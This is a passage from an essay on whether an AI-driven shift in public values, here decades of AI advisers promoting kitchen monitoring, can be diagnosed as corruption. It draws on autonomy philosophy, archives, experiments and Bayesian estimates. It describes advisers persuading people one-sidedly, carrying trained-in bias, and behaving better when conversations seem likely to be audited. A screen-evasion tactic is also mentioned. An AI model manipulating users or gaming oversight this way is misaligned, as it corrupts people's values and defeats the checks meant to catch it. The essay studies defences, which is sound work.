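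People can also stop reviewing their values when nobody has manipulated them. Ammann describes how grades can focus a student's attention on whatever the grades measure, until the student no longer notices a loss of curiosity. Similarly, if an AI assistant suggested only hobbies that suited a man's present tastes, he might never come across a reason to change them, even though he was free to.

### Choosing values one does not yet have

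Some changes are hard to assess because people can't know beforehand what they will come to value. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they care about. Paul's examples include having a child and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Choosing such an experience may look irrational by a person's old values but rational by the new ones. Ammann reads Paul as accepting that such changes happen even though the usual theory of rational choice can't justify them.

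Agnes Callard thinks that people can sometimes work towards a new value rationally, a process she calls aspiration. Aspirants act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect grasp of something good. Daniel is an aspirant because he can't yet hear what his friend hears in jazz, but has an inkling that it is there, and this guides his efforts. The process can therefore be rational even though Daniel isn't an impartial judge of it, either while jazz bores him or once he is enthusiastic about it.

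Aspiration would be too strict as a requirement for legitimate change, because people come to love towns they moved to for work and children they never planned to have. The requirement may also be too lenient, because a cult can supply the inkling that aspiration starts from. A good music teacher and a cult recruiter may both tell a doubtful beginner that it will all make sense in a year. The beginner's best protection is being able to leave after a month with friends and savings intact.

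### Good values with bad histories

A value can be good even if it came about in a bad way. For example, if an operation changes a selfish father's values and makes him better for his daughter, she has no reason to want the operation reversed.

De Marco considers a more realistic version, in which a state forces criminals to undergo brain treatments that increase empathy or reduce aggression. A treatment that changes them more deeply and lastingly will prevent crime better, but it is also more likely to undermine their freedom when they act on the new attitudes. Defenders of the bypassing view would not have this objection if an offender consented to the treatment, or if a new teaching method achieved the same result by engaging his judgment.

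The defect may also be repairable. Suppose an offender already believed that she shouldn't hurt people but often failed to notice when she did. After a drug increases her empathy, she can endorse the change on the basis of that belief. Someone who took pride in his aggression has no such basis, but De Marco suggests that therapy engaging his own judgment might help him find one.

### Does some content rule itself out?

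The opposite case is an oppressive value with an apparently good history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. If nobody has threatened or deceived her, and she has thought about her life and approves of it, she may count as autonomous under both Frankfurt's test and Christman's conditions.

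Paul Benson raised a similar case against Christman. A successful student feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the "right look", and spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She absorbed these standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched it happen. The most deeply absorbed influences can therefore pass Christman's first condition.

Some philosophers conclude that certain values can't be autonomous, however someone came to hold them. They call their theories strongly substantive, while procedural theories judge only how someone arrived at a value. Hill thinks the Deferential Wife makes a moral mistake by failing to respect herself as an equal. Susan Babbitt argues that full information and faultless reasoning might not help the wife, because servility has become part of her sense of who she is, and that she would need something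 closer to a conversion.

Susan Wolf argues that whether people are free depends on their abilities, not the content of their values. She imagines JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raised him to admire cruelty. Wolf thinks JoJo isn't free, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. In her view, someone who had that ability and chose cruelty anyway would be free.

Defenders of procedural theories reply that governing oneself is different from governing oneself well, and that counting only approved values as a person's own gives others an excuse to overrule people whose values they reject. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who live in seclusion and veil in public. They openly say that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the standing and reputation for modesty it brings. Narayan objects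 to treating such women as dupes.

In another reply, Christman says that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. This is also a problem for purely historical tests. Elsa, for example, might have read an honest account of the cult's drugs and asked for them. Anyone who still objects must explain why her consent isn't enough, perhaps because she could no longer withdraw it.

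Others look for a middle way. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that procedural conditions covering a person's past, present and future can account for willing slaves and deferential housewives without restricting what an autonomous person may value. Andrea Westlund compares two religious women who both accept a subordinate role, and counts as autonomous only the one who is prepared to engage with other people's criticisms, even if they don't persuade her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Lucas Swaine thinks ordinary autonomy is compatible with too many terrible acts to be worth valuing for its own sake, and proposes an "ethical autonomy" that combines self-rule with moral character.

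A test of a value's content would be the most direct way to catch a corrupted value, but its results depend on the values of whoever writes it. Slaveholders in 1780 might have listed contempt for property among the values no sound person could hold, and used that to dismiss abolitionists. In the monitoring case, most of the people who could write the test approve of monitoring. A test of how people came to hold a value lets through bad values that they adopt freely, but it depends less on its writers having the right values, provided they can still recognise deceit and coercion.

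Westlund's idea suggests a test that investigators could run without judging the content of the new value. They could present supporters of monitoring with the archived objections to it and see whether the supporters try to answer them. A refusal to consider the objections would be a bad sign, but a fluent answer would be only mildly reassuring, because people who have thoroughly absorbed an oppressive norm can often defend it confidently.

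## Checking causal history when the standards for a good history have shifted

In the monitoring case, people may no longer recognise deceit and coercion as they used to. Before the advisers arrived, most people would have said that giving a worried mother five reasons to put a listening device in her kitchen, and none against, was misleading. Thirty years later, most people say it spares her needless worry. A public inquiry reads thousands of such conversations and concludes that the advisers persuaded people fairly.

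A critic could ask whether the inquiry's members acquired their own idea of fairness fairly. To answer, they would need a standard for judging how people acquire such ideas, and the advisers may have changed that standard too. The same doubt applies to any further standard the members use, so reading more conversations won't end the regress.

Defining manipulation more carefully won't end it either. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define rational persuasion as open influence through reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. They say people might notice the difference in themselves, because someone who was rationally persuaded understands why they changed their mind and endorses the result, while someone who was manipulated feels "played". But if everyone's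 judgment has been corrupted, perhaps nobody will feel played. They also say there may be no sharp line between the two, and their example is the selective use of facts, which is how the advisers influenced the mother.

### When the rules of argument change too

The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed a similar difficulty in the history of liberalism. Srinivasan explains in *Whistling a Thin Tune* that Williams thought history vindicates an outlook only if people who held the earlier outlook and people who hold the later one both have reason to see the change as an improvement. He thought the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's meets this standard, because Einstein's theory explains the evidence for Newton's and includes Newton's as a special case, so a Newtonian has reason to accept it. He thought the change from the hierarchy of the old French monarchy to equal rights does not meet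 it, because people came to accept the forms of argument liberals use for equality as part of the same change. Williams concluded that liberal ideas prevailed, but not necessarily by winning an argument.

The inquiry could use this two-sided test by looking for rules of persuasion that both the archived citizens and today's citizens accept. If both think an adviser should disclose who pays for it, the inquiry can hold the advisers to that rule without deciding whose idea of fairness is better.

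A change that fails the test may still be sound. Srinivasan argues that Williams was too easy on science, because he compared modern physics only with its close predecessors. People who consulted oracles would have had no reason of their own to think physics was an improvement. Srinivasan also discusses Wittgenstein's example of a king brought up to believe that the world began with him. Someone might convert the king to a different view, but could not prove it to him from what he already believed. Srinivasan thinks such a conversion could still be rational if it drew on abilities like attentiveness and empathy. Some slaveholders who turned against slavery may have changed their minds in this way.

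Srinivasan also describes, but does not defend, a bolder reply to the regress. People whose outlook really is reliable may use it to conclude that it is reliable, even though nobody outside it would accept their reasoning. This reasoning is circular in the same way that Alston found tests of perception to be. It seems more respectable when the outlook can also explain why others disagree, but many outlooks can do that. Supporters of monitoring can say that the farmers object because they have never known a safe home, and the farmers can say that the supporters have forgotten what privacy was like.

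### Approval produced by the power it supports

Williams also proposed a test that doesn't require judging whether persuasion was fair. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) argues that a state must justify its power to everyone it governs, since otherwise its rule is merely successful domination. Because a state can drill people into accepting its rule, Williams adds the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

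The principle addresses the regress directly because it concerns where approval came from, however reasonable that approval seems to those who give it. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) quotes an example from an earlier book by Williams, in which people think their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and trust the instructors because they think the society that appointed them is just. They can begin to escape this circle by asking whether they have any independent way to assess the instructors.

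Suppose the company behind the advisers also sells the kitchen devices and stores the recordings. The approval its advisers produced now supports its power to listen, so under the principle the inquiry should set that approval aside. This doesn't show that monitoring is wrong, and the inquiry can still count approval that came from elsewhere, such as from a nurse who has treated beaten children for twenty years. In the earlier book, Williams applied the idea to people whose only reason for accepting a claim is that somebody's power made them accept it. The inquiry would therefore have to ask supporters what other reasons they have and check where those reasons came from. A supporter who cites a fall in child deaths has an independent reason only if someone other than the company counted the deaths.

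It is less clear that the advisers exercise coercive power, since they only talk to people, who can switch them off. The principle fits best if the law forces households to accept the devices or if one company controls nearly everything people hear on the subject.

Aytac objects that the principle tests whether people have good grounds for their beliefs, although Williams wanted it to detect domination. For example, when a police officer arrests a violent man, a neighbour may feel so relieved that she becomes careless about other dangers. The officer's power has given her an unfounded belief, but he hasn't coerced her. In Aytac's main example, a ruler mistreats one group, and everyone else accepts her rule only because the mistreatment makes them feel attached to her. The principle discounts their acceptance, although she didn't use her power on them. Aytac would therefore discount acceptance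 only if the power alone created it and somebody exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept.

This may be a sensible change to a theory of when a state is legitimate, but it makes the principle less useful for detecting corruption. A man who never used an adviser might come to like monitoring because all his friends did. Under Aytac's version his approval might count, since arguably nobody exercised power over him. But his approval is no better as evidence about monitoring than his friends' approval.

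Both versions also require us to decide whether power produced someone's acceptance, which means asking whether she would have accepted the justification without that power. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, argues that this question often has no clear answer, because things could have gone many ways without that power. Some influence by the powerful is also harmless, as when schools force children to learn Boyle's law in physics. Newey expects people to separate education from indoctrination according to the politics they already have. A supporter of monitoring would compare the advisers to physics teachers, while an opponent would compare them to a ministry of propaganda. Williams conceded that the hard part is deciding what "produced by" means.

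### Debunking a value by its origin

A value can have a suspicious origin even if nobody powerful instilled it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that somebody gave them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

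Debunking arguments have two premises. The first is that a particular process produced a value, and the second is that this process would have produced the value whether or not the value was correct. Street's argument about natural selection has this form.

The inquiry could use the farming districts to test the first premise. To test part of the second, it could look for a province where the devices were faulty and child deaths never fell. If the advisers there praised monitoring just as warmly and approval rose just as much, approval did not depend on whether monitoring protected children. That would discredit one of the main reasons people give, though it wouldn't show how much privacy matters.

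An obvious objection is that the same reasoning threatens nearly every value. People's old attachment to privacy, for example, may have come from husbands who didn't want the neighbours to hear. Srinivasan calls such histories critical genealogies. The best-known is Nietzsche's, which traces modern morality to a bloody series of historical accidents rather than to divine revelation or rational insight. An adviser could tell a persuasive story like this about privacy, and people might give up a good value because of it.

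Dale and Saad distinguish local debunking arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all values in a domain such as morality. They consider global arguments arguably the least plausible. When an argument would overturn a large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Also, if all our values are suspect, we have no way to correct them, because our choice of a standard for doing so is suspect too, even one as cautious as following whatever moral theory is true.

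Local arguments are more useful, but they can also go too far. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system that learns to reject prejudice against animals because the prejudice comes from our tribal tendencies. It might then reject the belief that friends and family have special importance, since that belief could have the same source. People who discover that the advisers favored safety could overreach in the same way and abandon everything they have learned about abuse over thirty years.

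The second premise also assumes that a value can be incorrect regardless of what people think of it. Showing that table manners arose by accident doesn't debunk them, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. If the value of privacy depends on attitudes too, its origin may matter less. Dale and Saad point out that origin could still matter if the standard is what people would value after fully informed reflection, because people might drop a value because of where it came from.

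### Records made before anyone knew the outcome

Some evidence about a history, such as a record of who said what to whom and when, requires very little judgment about what is fair. In the monitoring case, an archivist could collect a random sample of conversations each month, with the users' consent, along with the company's instructions to its engineers and its payments to outside groups. The archivist would seal copies before anyone knew which way opinion would go, because a company that already knows approval has reached 80% can write a history in which people worked everything out for themselves.

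The inquiry could then count how often the advisers mentioned arguments on each side. Suppose they mentioned at least one common argument for monitoring in 60% of the relevant conversations, but mentioned any of the ten most common archived objections in only 4%. Members who see nothing wrong with this can still report the numbers accurately, and a farmer or a foreign government can draw a different conclusion from them.

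A company that expects an inquiry can give its instructions aloud, or train a bias into the advisers without writing down why. It could also train them to behave better in conversations that the archivist seems likely to sample. Honest records can mislead too. A lopsided count may only show that one side had weak arguments, as when a doctor spends longer on the case against smoking than on the case for it. If there are billions of conversations, the inquiry will probably need AI to read them, and it should not use the advisers themselves.

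Financial records can show who gained from the change. A company that earned a fee for every kitchen device had a motive to promote them, and if it also controlled the advisers, it had the means. But people often gain from good changes too. Enslaved people gained the most from abolition and many campaigned for it, and this doesn't count against abolition. A company can also hide its gains behind a foundation, and a rival can plant a payment to make an honest campaigner look bribed. There may even be no culprit, because a slight bias towards safety could be an accident of training. Knowing who gained is therefore most useful for deciding which records to examine first.

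### Persuading people of the opposite

An experiment could show how much the advisers' success depended on what they argued for. Volunteers from the farming districts would talk to an adviser for a month. Half would get the ordinary one, and half a copy that favored privacy as slightly and constantly as the original favored safety.

Suppose the ordinary adviser raises approval of monitoring by 15 points and the copy lowers it by 14. The method then works about equally well in either direction, so its success in persuading most of the country is little evidence for or against monitoring. If the copy lowers approval by only 2 points, the arguments for monitoring may be better, or the volunteers may have been more willing to move towards safety for some other reason.

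To help interpret the result, researchers could repeat the experiment on factual questions with known answers, such as whether a harvest rose or fell in a particular year. If the advisers can persuade people of the false answer as easily as the true one, their success on moral questions also deserves less trust.

The company could rig the experiment by supplying a weak copy, so that its method seemed to work only for the better cause. It would be safer to have an independent team build the copy and to pay the team according to how many people the copy persuades. Equal success could also have an innocent explanation. A good barrister can often win either side of a close case, and that doesn't make the verdict wrong. A month of conversation may also work quite differently from thirty years of it. The volunteers could leave with worse values than they came with, so the researchers should warn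 them and keep the experiment small.

### Taking the influence away

The inquiry could also ask people to stop using the advisers and see whether their approval of monitoring lasts. This would partly answer the question that Newey considers unclear, because the inquiry would observe real people living without the influence instead of imagining a world without it.

Suppose a thousand households give up their advisers for two years. Approval among them falls from 80% to 55%, but stays near 80% in similar households that keep theirs. Continued contact was probably sustaining much of the approval. If approval instead stays at 80% in both groups, people may have good reasons for it, or the advisers may have changed them permanently. Many East Germans still favored state provision long after East Germany ceased to exist.

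Sound values can fade without support too. A man who leaves his church may give less to charity because nobody reminds him any more, but his earlier generosity wasn't corrupt. In the trial, people who miss a helpful adviser might resent the authorities who took it away, and turn against monitoring for that reason alone. The company could produce the opposite error by putting the same message into films and school lessons, so switching off the advisers would remove little of the influence. Some households would probably also borrow a neighbour's adviser and not admit it.

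### Screening arguments before people hear them

The 2024 memo on traps proposes screening arguments with its hoped-for test for exploited flaws in the brain. Before real people heard an argument, a very capable AI system would try it on a simulated person and flag it if it worked by exploiting a flaw.

This screen would need examples of normal persuasion to compare with, which brings the regress back. If developers collected the examples after people had spent thirty years with the advisers, the advisers' influence would count as normal. The developers would need examples from before the advisers arrived or from people who never used them. The simulation would also have to be accurate, and people would have to trust whoever ran it. A manipulator with access to the screen could keep revising an argument until it passed, much as attackers search for inputs that fool an image classifier. The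 screen might also flag a good influence. The prison guard who turned against the death penalty within a minute of watching an execution might look like someone whose brain had malfunctioned.

One reader of the memo suggested checking only whether the change could be reversed, which would avoid the need for examples of normal persuasion. But this check would flag some of the best changes along with the worst, because a committed opponent of slavery might be very hard to persuade to support it again.

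The memo's other proposal, a zero-knowledge proof that a value system has some agreed property, doesn't require simulating anybody. If people chose the property before the advisers arrived, later corruption could not affect that choice, but it could affect how programmers translated the property into something a computer can check. A rule against punishing political remarks, for example, gives little protection if the program classes a complaint about the police, made over dinner, as a domestic matter. A dishonest prover might also prove the property for one value system and then teach people another, unless a cryptographic commitment fixed which system the proof was about. The memo also mentions zero-knowledge arguments, a weaker version that is secure only if cheats have limited computing power, and that may be a poor assumption about a very advanced AI. Most people can't check the mathematics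 themselves, so they would have to rely on verification software, which the advisers may well have written.

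## Combining the checks and acting on an alarm

An inquiry that relied on only one of the proposed checks would be easy to mislead. For example, a forger could alter the archive to hide how much values had changed. If the inquiry also consulted the farmers and the company's accounts, the forger would have to corrupt those too. Combining checks therefore helps most when no single influence can corrupt them all.

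| Check | What it can reveal | What can defeat it | When to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived snapshots | Change, and which reasons people dropped | Altered records, or readers who misunderstand them | Before the change |
| Reference populations | The effect of exposure, and direction on some narrow questions | Contact with the exposed majority | Before, with a first survey of both groups |
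| Parallel reflection processes | Whether separate groups reach the same view | A shared adviser, starting point or human weakness | Before, or later with unexposed recruits |
| Cultural diversity | That others kept a standard, and direction if a way of life visibly fails | Copying, or advisers used everywhere | Long before, since cultures take generations to form |
| Causal history | How the change came about, which is indirect evidence of direction | Missing records, or changed standards of fair persuasion | Records before, analysis later |
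| Ulysses contracts | Nothing, but they can buy time for the other checks | Enforcers who have changed too | Before the change |

None of these checks reliably shows whether a change was for the worse, so investigators have to infer this from findings that are more likely after corruption than after improvement.

### What must exist before the change

If the inquiry begins only after thirty years, investigators can still interview people who moved between the city and the farming districts. But they can't go back and survey the farmers before the advisers arrived, or recover conversations that nobody saved.

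Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe the same problem with today's chatbots. Researchers can't find out what a chatbot would have answered last year to a question nobody asked at the time. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to ask many models the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. Their system, AI Watchman, does this weekly on hundreds of topics. In September 2025, as Texas legislators debated restricting abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. The rise had disappeared a week later. Its cause is unknown, but without weekly records probably nobody would have noticed it.

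Such records require many answers. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 20 repeats, a weekly survey of 300 topics would need 312,000 answers a year from each model in each language. The survey would record only the models' answers and would not show what their users came to value.

A comparison group could help with that. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes a randomised trial that follows people over time to study how prolonged use of language models affects their perceptions of others. Researchers could ask about values in a similar trial, although people who don't already use chatbots will become harder to find.

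Finnveden's *Project ideas* gives two more reasons to start early. An institution may need years to earn people's trust. People may also agree to rely on a method while nobody knows which side it will favor. Once they know, those who dislike its answers have a motive to call it unreliable.

### An estimate for the monitoring case

Suppose investigators start with a 20% credence that the new approval of monitoring is a corruption and an 80% credence that it is an improvement, which gives odds of 1 to 4 for corruption. Here "corruption" means a change for the worse, because on the account that defines it by process alone, a bad history would be enough to establish corruption.

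The archive shows that most people now disagree with their predecessors, but that is expected either way, so the odds don't move.

The sealed records show that the company told its engineers to leave out the most common objections to monitoring. The inquiry estimates that it would find a record this bad after 60% of corruptions but only 10% of improvements. Such a record is therefore six times as likely after corruption as after improvement, which raises the odds of corruption to 6 to 4, or a credence of 60%.

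Finally, most people who have lived for years both with and without the advisers prefer privacy. The inquiry judges this twice as likely under corruption as without it. If the finding is independent of the company's record, the odds of corruption become 12 to 4, a credence of 75%.

But perhaps pollsters interviewed these people a week after newspapers published the company's instructions, and the scandal turned them against monitoring. Their answers would then give the inquiry no new evidence, and its credence should stay at 60%. If the scandal influenced only some of them, its credence should be somewhere in between.

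Repeated double counting can do much more damage. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* mathematically models people who measure some quantity and also consult an AI adviser that learns from their opinions. They treat its answers as independent evidence, although the answers partly reflect what they told it. In the model, a group of 100 users with one adviser is certain to settle on a false estimate if the adviser and the users each give the other's opinions more than a tenth of their full weight. The inquiry's members could make a similar mistake if they kept asking one AI system to summarise the evidence and one another's views.

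The ratios of 6 and 2 are judgments, because the inquiry has no agreed list of past corruptions that would let it count how many left bad records. The table below keeps the ratio for the second finding at 2 and varies the other assumptions.

| Starting credence in corruption | How many times likelier the bad record is under corruption | Credence after the record alone | Credence after both findings, if independent |
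|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 12 | 75% | 86% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% | 60% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 43% |
| 5% | 6 | 24% | 39% |
| 50% | 6 | 86% | 92% |

A supporter of monitoring might say that people often campaign one-sidedly for good causes too. If she expects to find such a record after 40% of improvements, her ratio is 1.5, and she ends at 43% rather than 75%. The inquiry can't prove her wrong, but it can ask its members, along with some farmers and foreign historians, to write down their ratios before anyone opens the records. That would make it harder for them to pick a ratio to get the answer they want. The inquiry could then publish the whole range of results.

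### Who reads the alarm

Even a credence of 75% helps only if somebody acts on it, and most of the people who could act have used the advisers for thirty years. They could explain away both findings by saying that the engineers left out the objections because the objections were bad, and that people who have lived in both places are nostalgic.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this kind of cultural change conceals itself, so consultations, boycotts and elections are not enough to stop it. Sahoo proposes an index that measures how much humans, rather than AI systems, create culture, choose what others see and provide company. The index also measures how diverse AI-generated culture is. If any part of the index fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators would have to hold a review, and the organisations deploying the AI would bear the burden of proof.

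A numerical trigger like this needs little interpretation, but it can miss slow drift. Approval of monitoring rose by two points a year. If part of Sahoo's index fell at that rate, and only a fall of three points in one year triggered a review, it could fall by 60 points in thirty years without being reviewed. A second trigger, for a total fall of ten points from a fixed starting year, would prompt a review after about five years. The diversity measure compares AI output with the diversity of human culture, so its score could also stay the same while both became narrower. Sahoo accepts that regulators would then have to recalibrate it.

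Sahoo would have assemblies of citizens chosen by lot set the thresholds and review new kinds of cultural AI before their release. People could then decide before the new system has influenced them, though older systems may already have done so. Sahoo acknowledges that organised interests could capture these assemblies, and that a community might freely choose the change the index is meant to prevent. Sahoo would respect that choice but preserve the means to reverse it.

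American agencies that manage land and wildlife have some experience with rules fixed in advance. Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, define a trigger as a commitment negotiated in advance to take a specified action if monitoring shows a particular result. A similarly titled article, *Decision making triggers in adaptive management*, found that enforcement depended partly on which laws applied and how specifically agencies had worded the triggers. People also disputed who should design, interpret and pay for the monitoring, and which baseline to use. We should expect worse disputes when monitoring values, because they are harder to measure than land and wildlife.

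The inquiry could also bring in outside readers. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) propose a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would investigate AI influence campaigns and publish verified reports. To detect swarms, which are large groups of AI-controlled accounts that pose as independent people, they recommend checking who is behind the messages and whether the accounts are coordinated, so that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. But genuine grassroots movements can look coordinated too, and governments could misuse such a system against their opponents. The system might also miss the advisers, which are openly artificial and need no fake accounts. Outside readers can also have their own interests, or may have used the same advisers at home.

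Dividing the work would limit the damage from any one weakness. A numerical trigger could open the records automatically, and outsiders could publish a report with their interpretation. Citizens could keep the final vote, but only hold it after the report was published. The arrangement would still fail if citizens repealed it or ignored the report.

### False alarms and missed ones

In practice, a warning sign can have several possible explanations. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that a growing share of conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The rise was clearest after May 2025, around when Anthropic released new Claude models. It may reflect a change in the models, a change in who submitted feedback, or an increase in users' trust in AI.

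Some alarms about AI may already have been false. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that AI affected the 2024 elections less than people claimed, partly because mass persuasion is hard. But this argument, like the evidence on political canvassing, applies less to advisers that people consult every day.

To miss fewer corruptions, an inquiry has to accept more false alarms. Suppose it examines 100 value changes, of which 20 are corruptions and 80 are improvements. A sensitive alarm might catch 18 of the corruptions but also flag 24 of the improvements. A strict alarm might flag only 4 improvements but catch only 10 corruptions. The sensitive alarm would be enough to justify a minor step, such as opening records, but withholding a benefit from people would need stronger evidence.

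A false alarm often harms the people the change would have helped. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, the law made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices". This supposedly cautious transition lasted four years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also warns that responding to new technology without measuring its effects could leave things worse than before.

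A missed alarm does the most harm if people make the bad change permanent. Suppose parliament plans to put a device in every kitchen and to make private channels technically impossible. Only the second step would be permanent. If the plan is an improvement, the devices will save 35 children a year and closing private channels will save another 5.

A two-year pause on the whole plan would then lead to 80 extra deaths if the change is an improvement, while a pause only on closing private channels would lead to 10. Suppose that, if the change is a corruption, either pause has a one-in-four chance of preventing the permanent loss. The table shows how bad that loss would have to be to justify each pause, ignoring any harm the devices do in the meantime.

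| Credence in corruption | Loss that justifies pausing the whole plan | Loss that justifies pausing only the closing of private channels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | As bad as 1,280 deaths | As bad as 160 deaths |
| 60% | As bad as 213 deaths | As bad as 27 deaths |
| 75% | As bad as 107 deaths | As bad as 13 deaths |

The choice of pause matters more here than whether the credence is 60% or 75%. If permanently losing private conversation would be as bad as 50 deaths, then at either credence the narrow pause is justified and the full pause is not.

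But people disagree about how bad that loss would be. Citizens who no longer see any point in private conversation might say it would be no loss at all, and then even near certainty that they had been corrupted wouldn't justify a pause to them. The inquiry should therefore publish the thresholds and ask both the farmers and the majority how bad the loss would be. It could also report what people in the archive said about losing private conversation.

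### Responses that can be undone

During a two-year pause, the inquiry could run the trial in which some households give up their advisers. Suppose approval of monitoring would fall sharply among these households in 60% of cases of corruption and 15% of cases of improvement. A sharp fall would then raise a 75% credence in corruption to 92%, and the absence of one would lower it to 59%.

Some responses, such as another campaign of persuasion, are harder to undo than they look. Finnveden warns that people may ask AI assistants to shield them from arguments for views they now find repugnant. If one of those views is correct, they might never discover it.

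Holding old values in place can also do more harm as circumstances change, so a pause that makes sense for two years may be a mistake after twenty. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates people and their personal AI assistants, and allows for both gradual changes, such as an ageing population, and sudden shocks that make once-useful values obsolete.

The pause should end automatically unless the inquiry has found new evidence for extending it. Otherwise, opponents of monitoring could keep renewing a pause meant as a precaution and block monitoring permanently, while children it might have saved continued to die.
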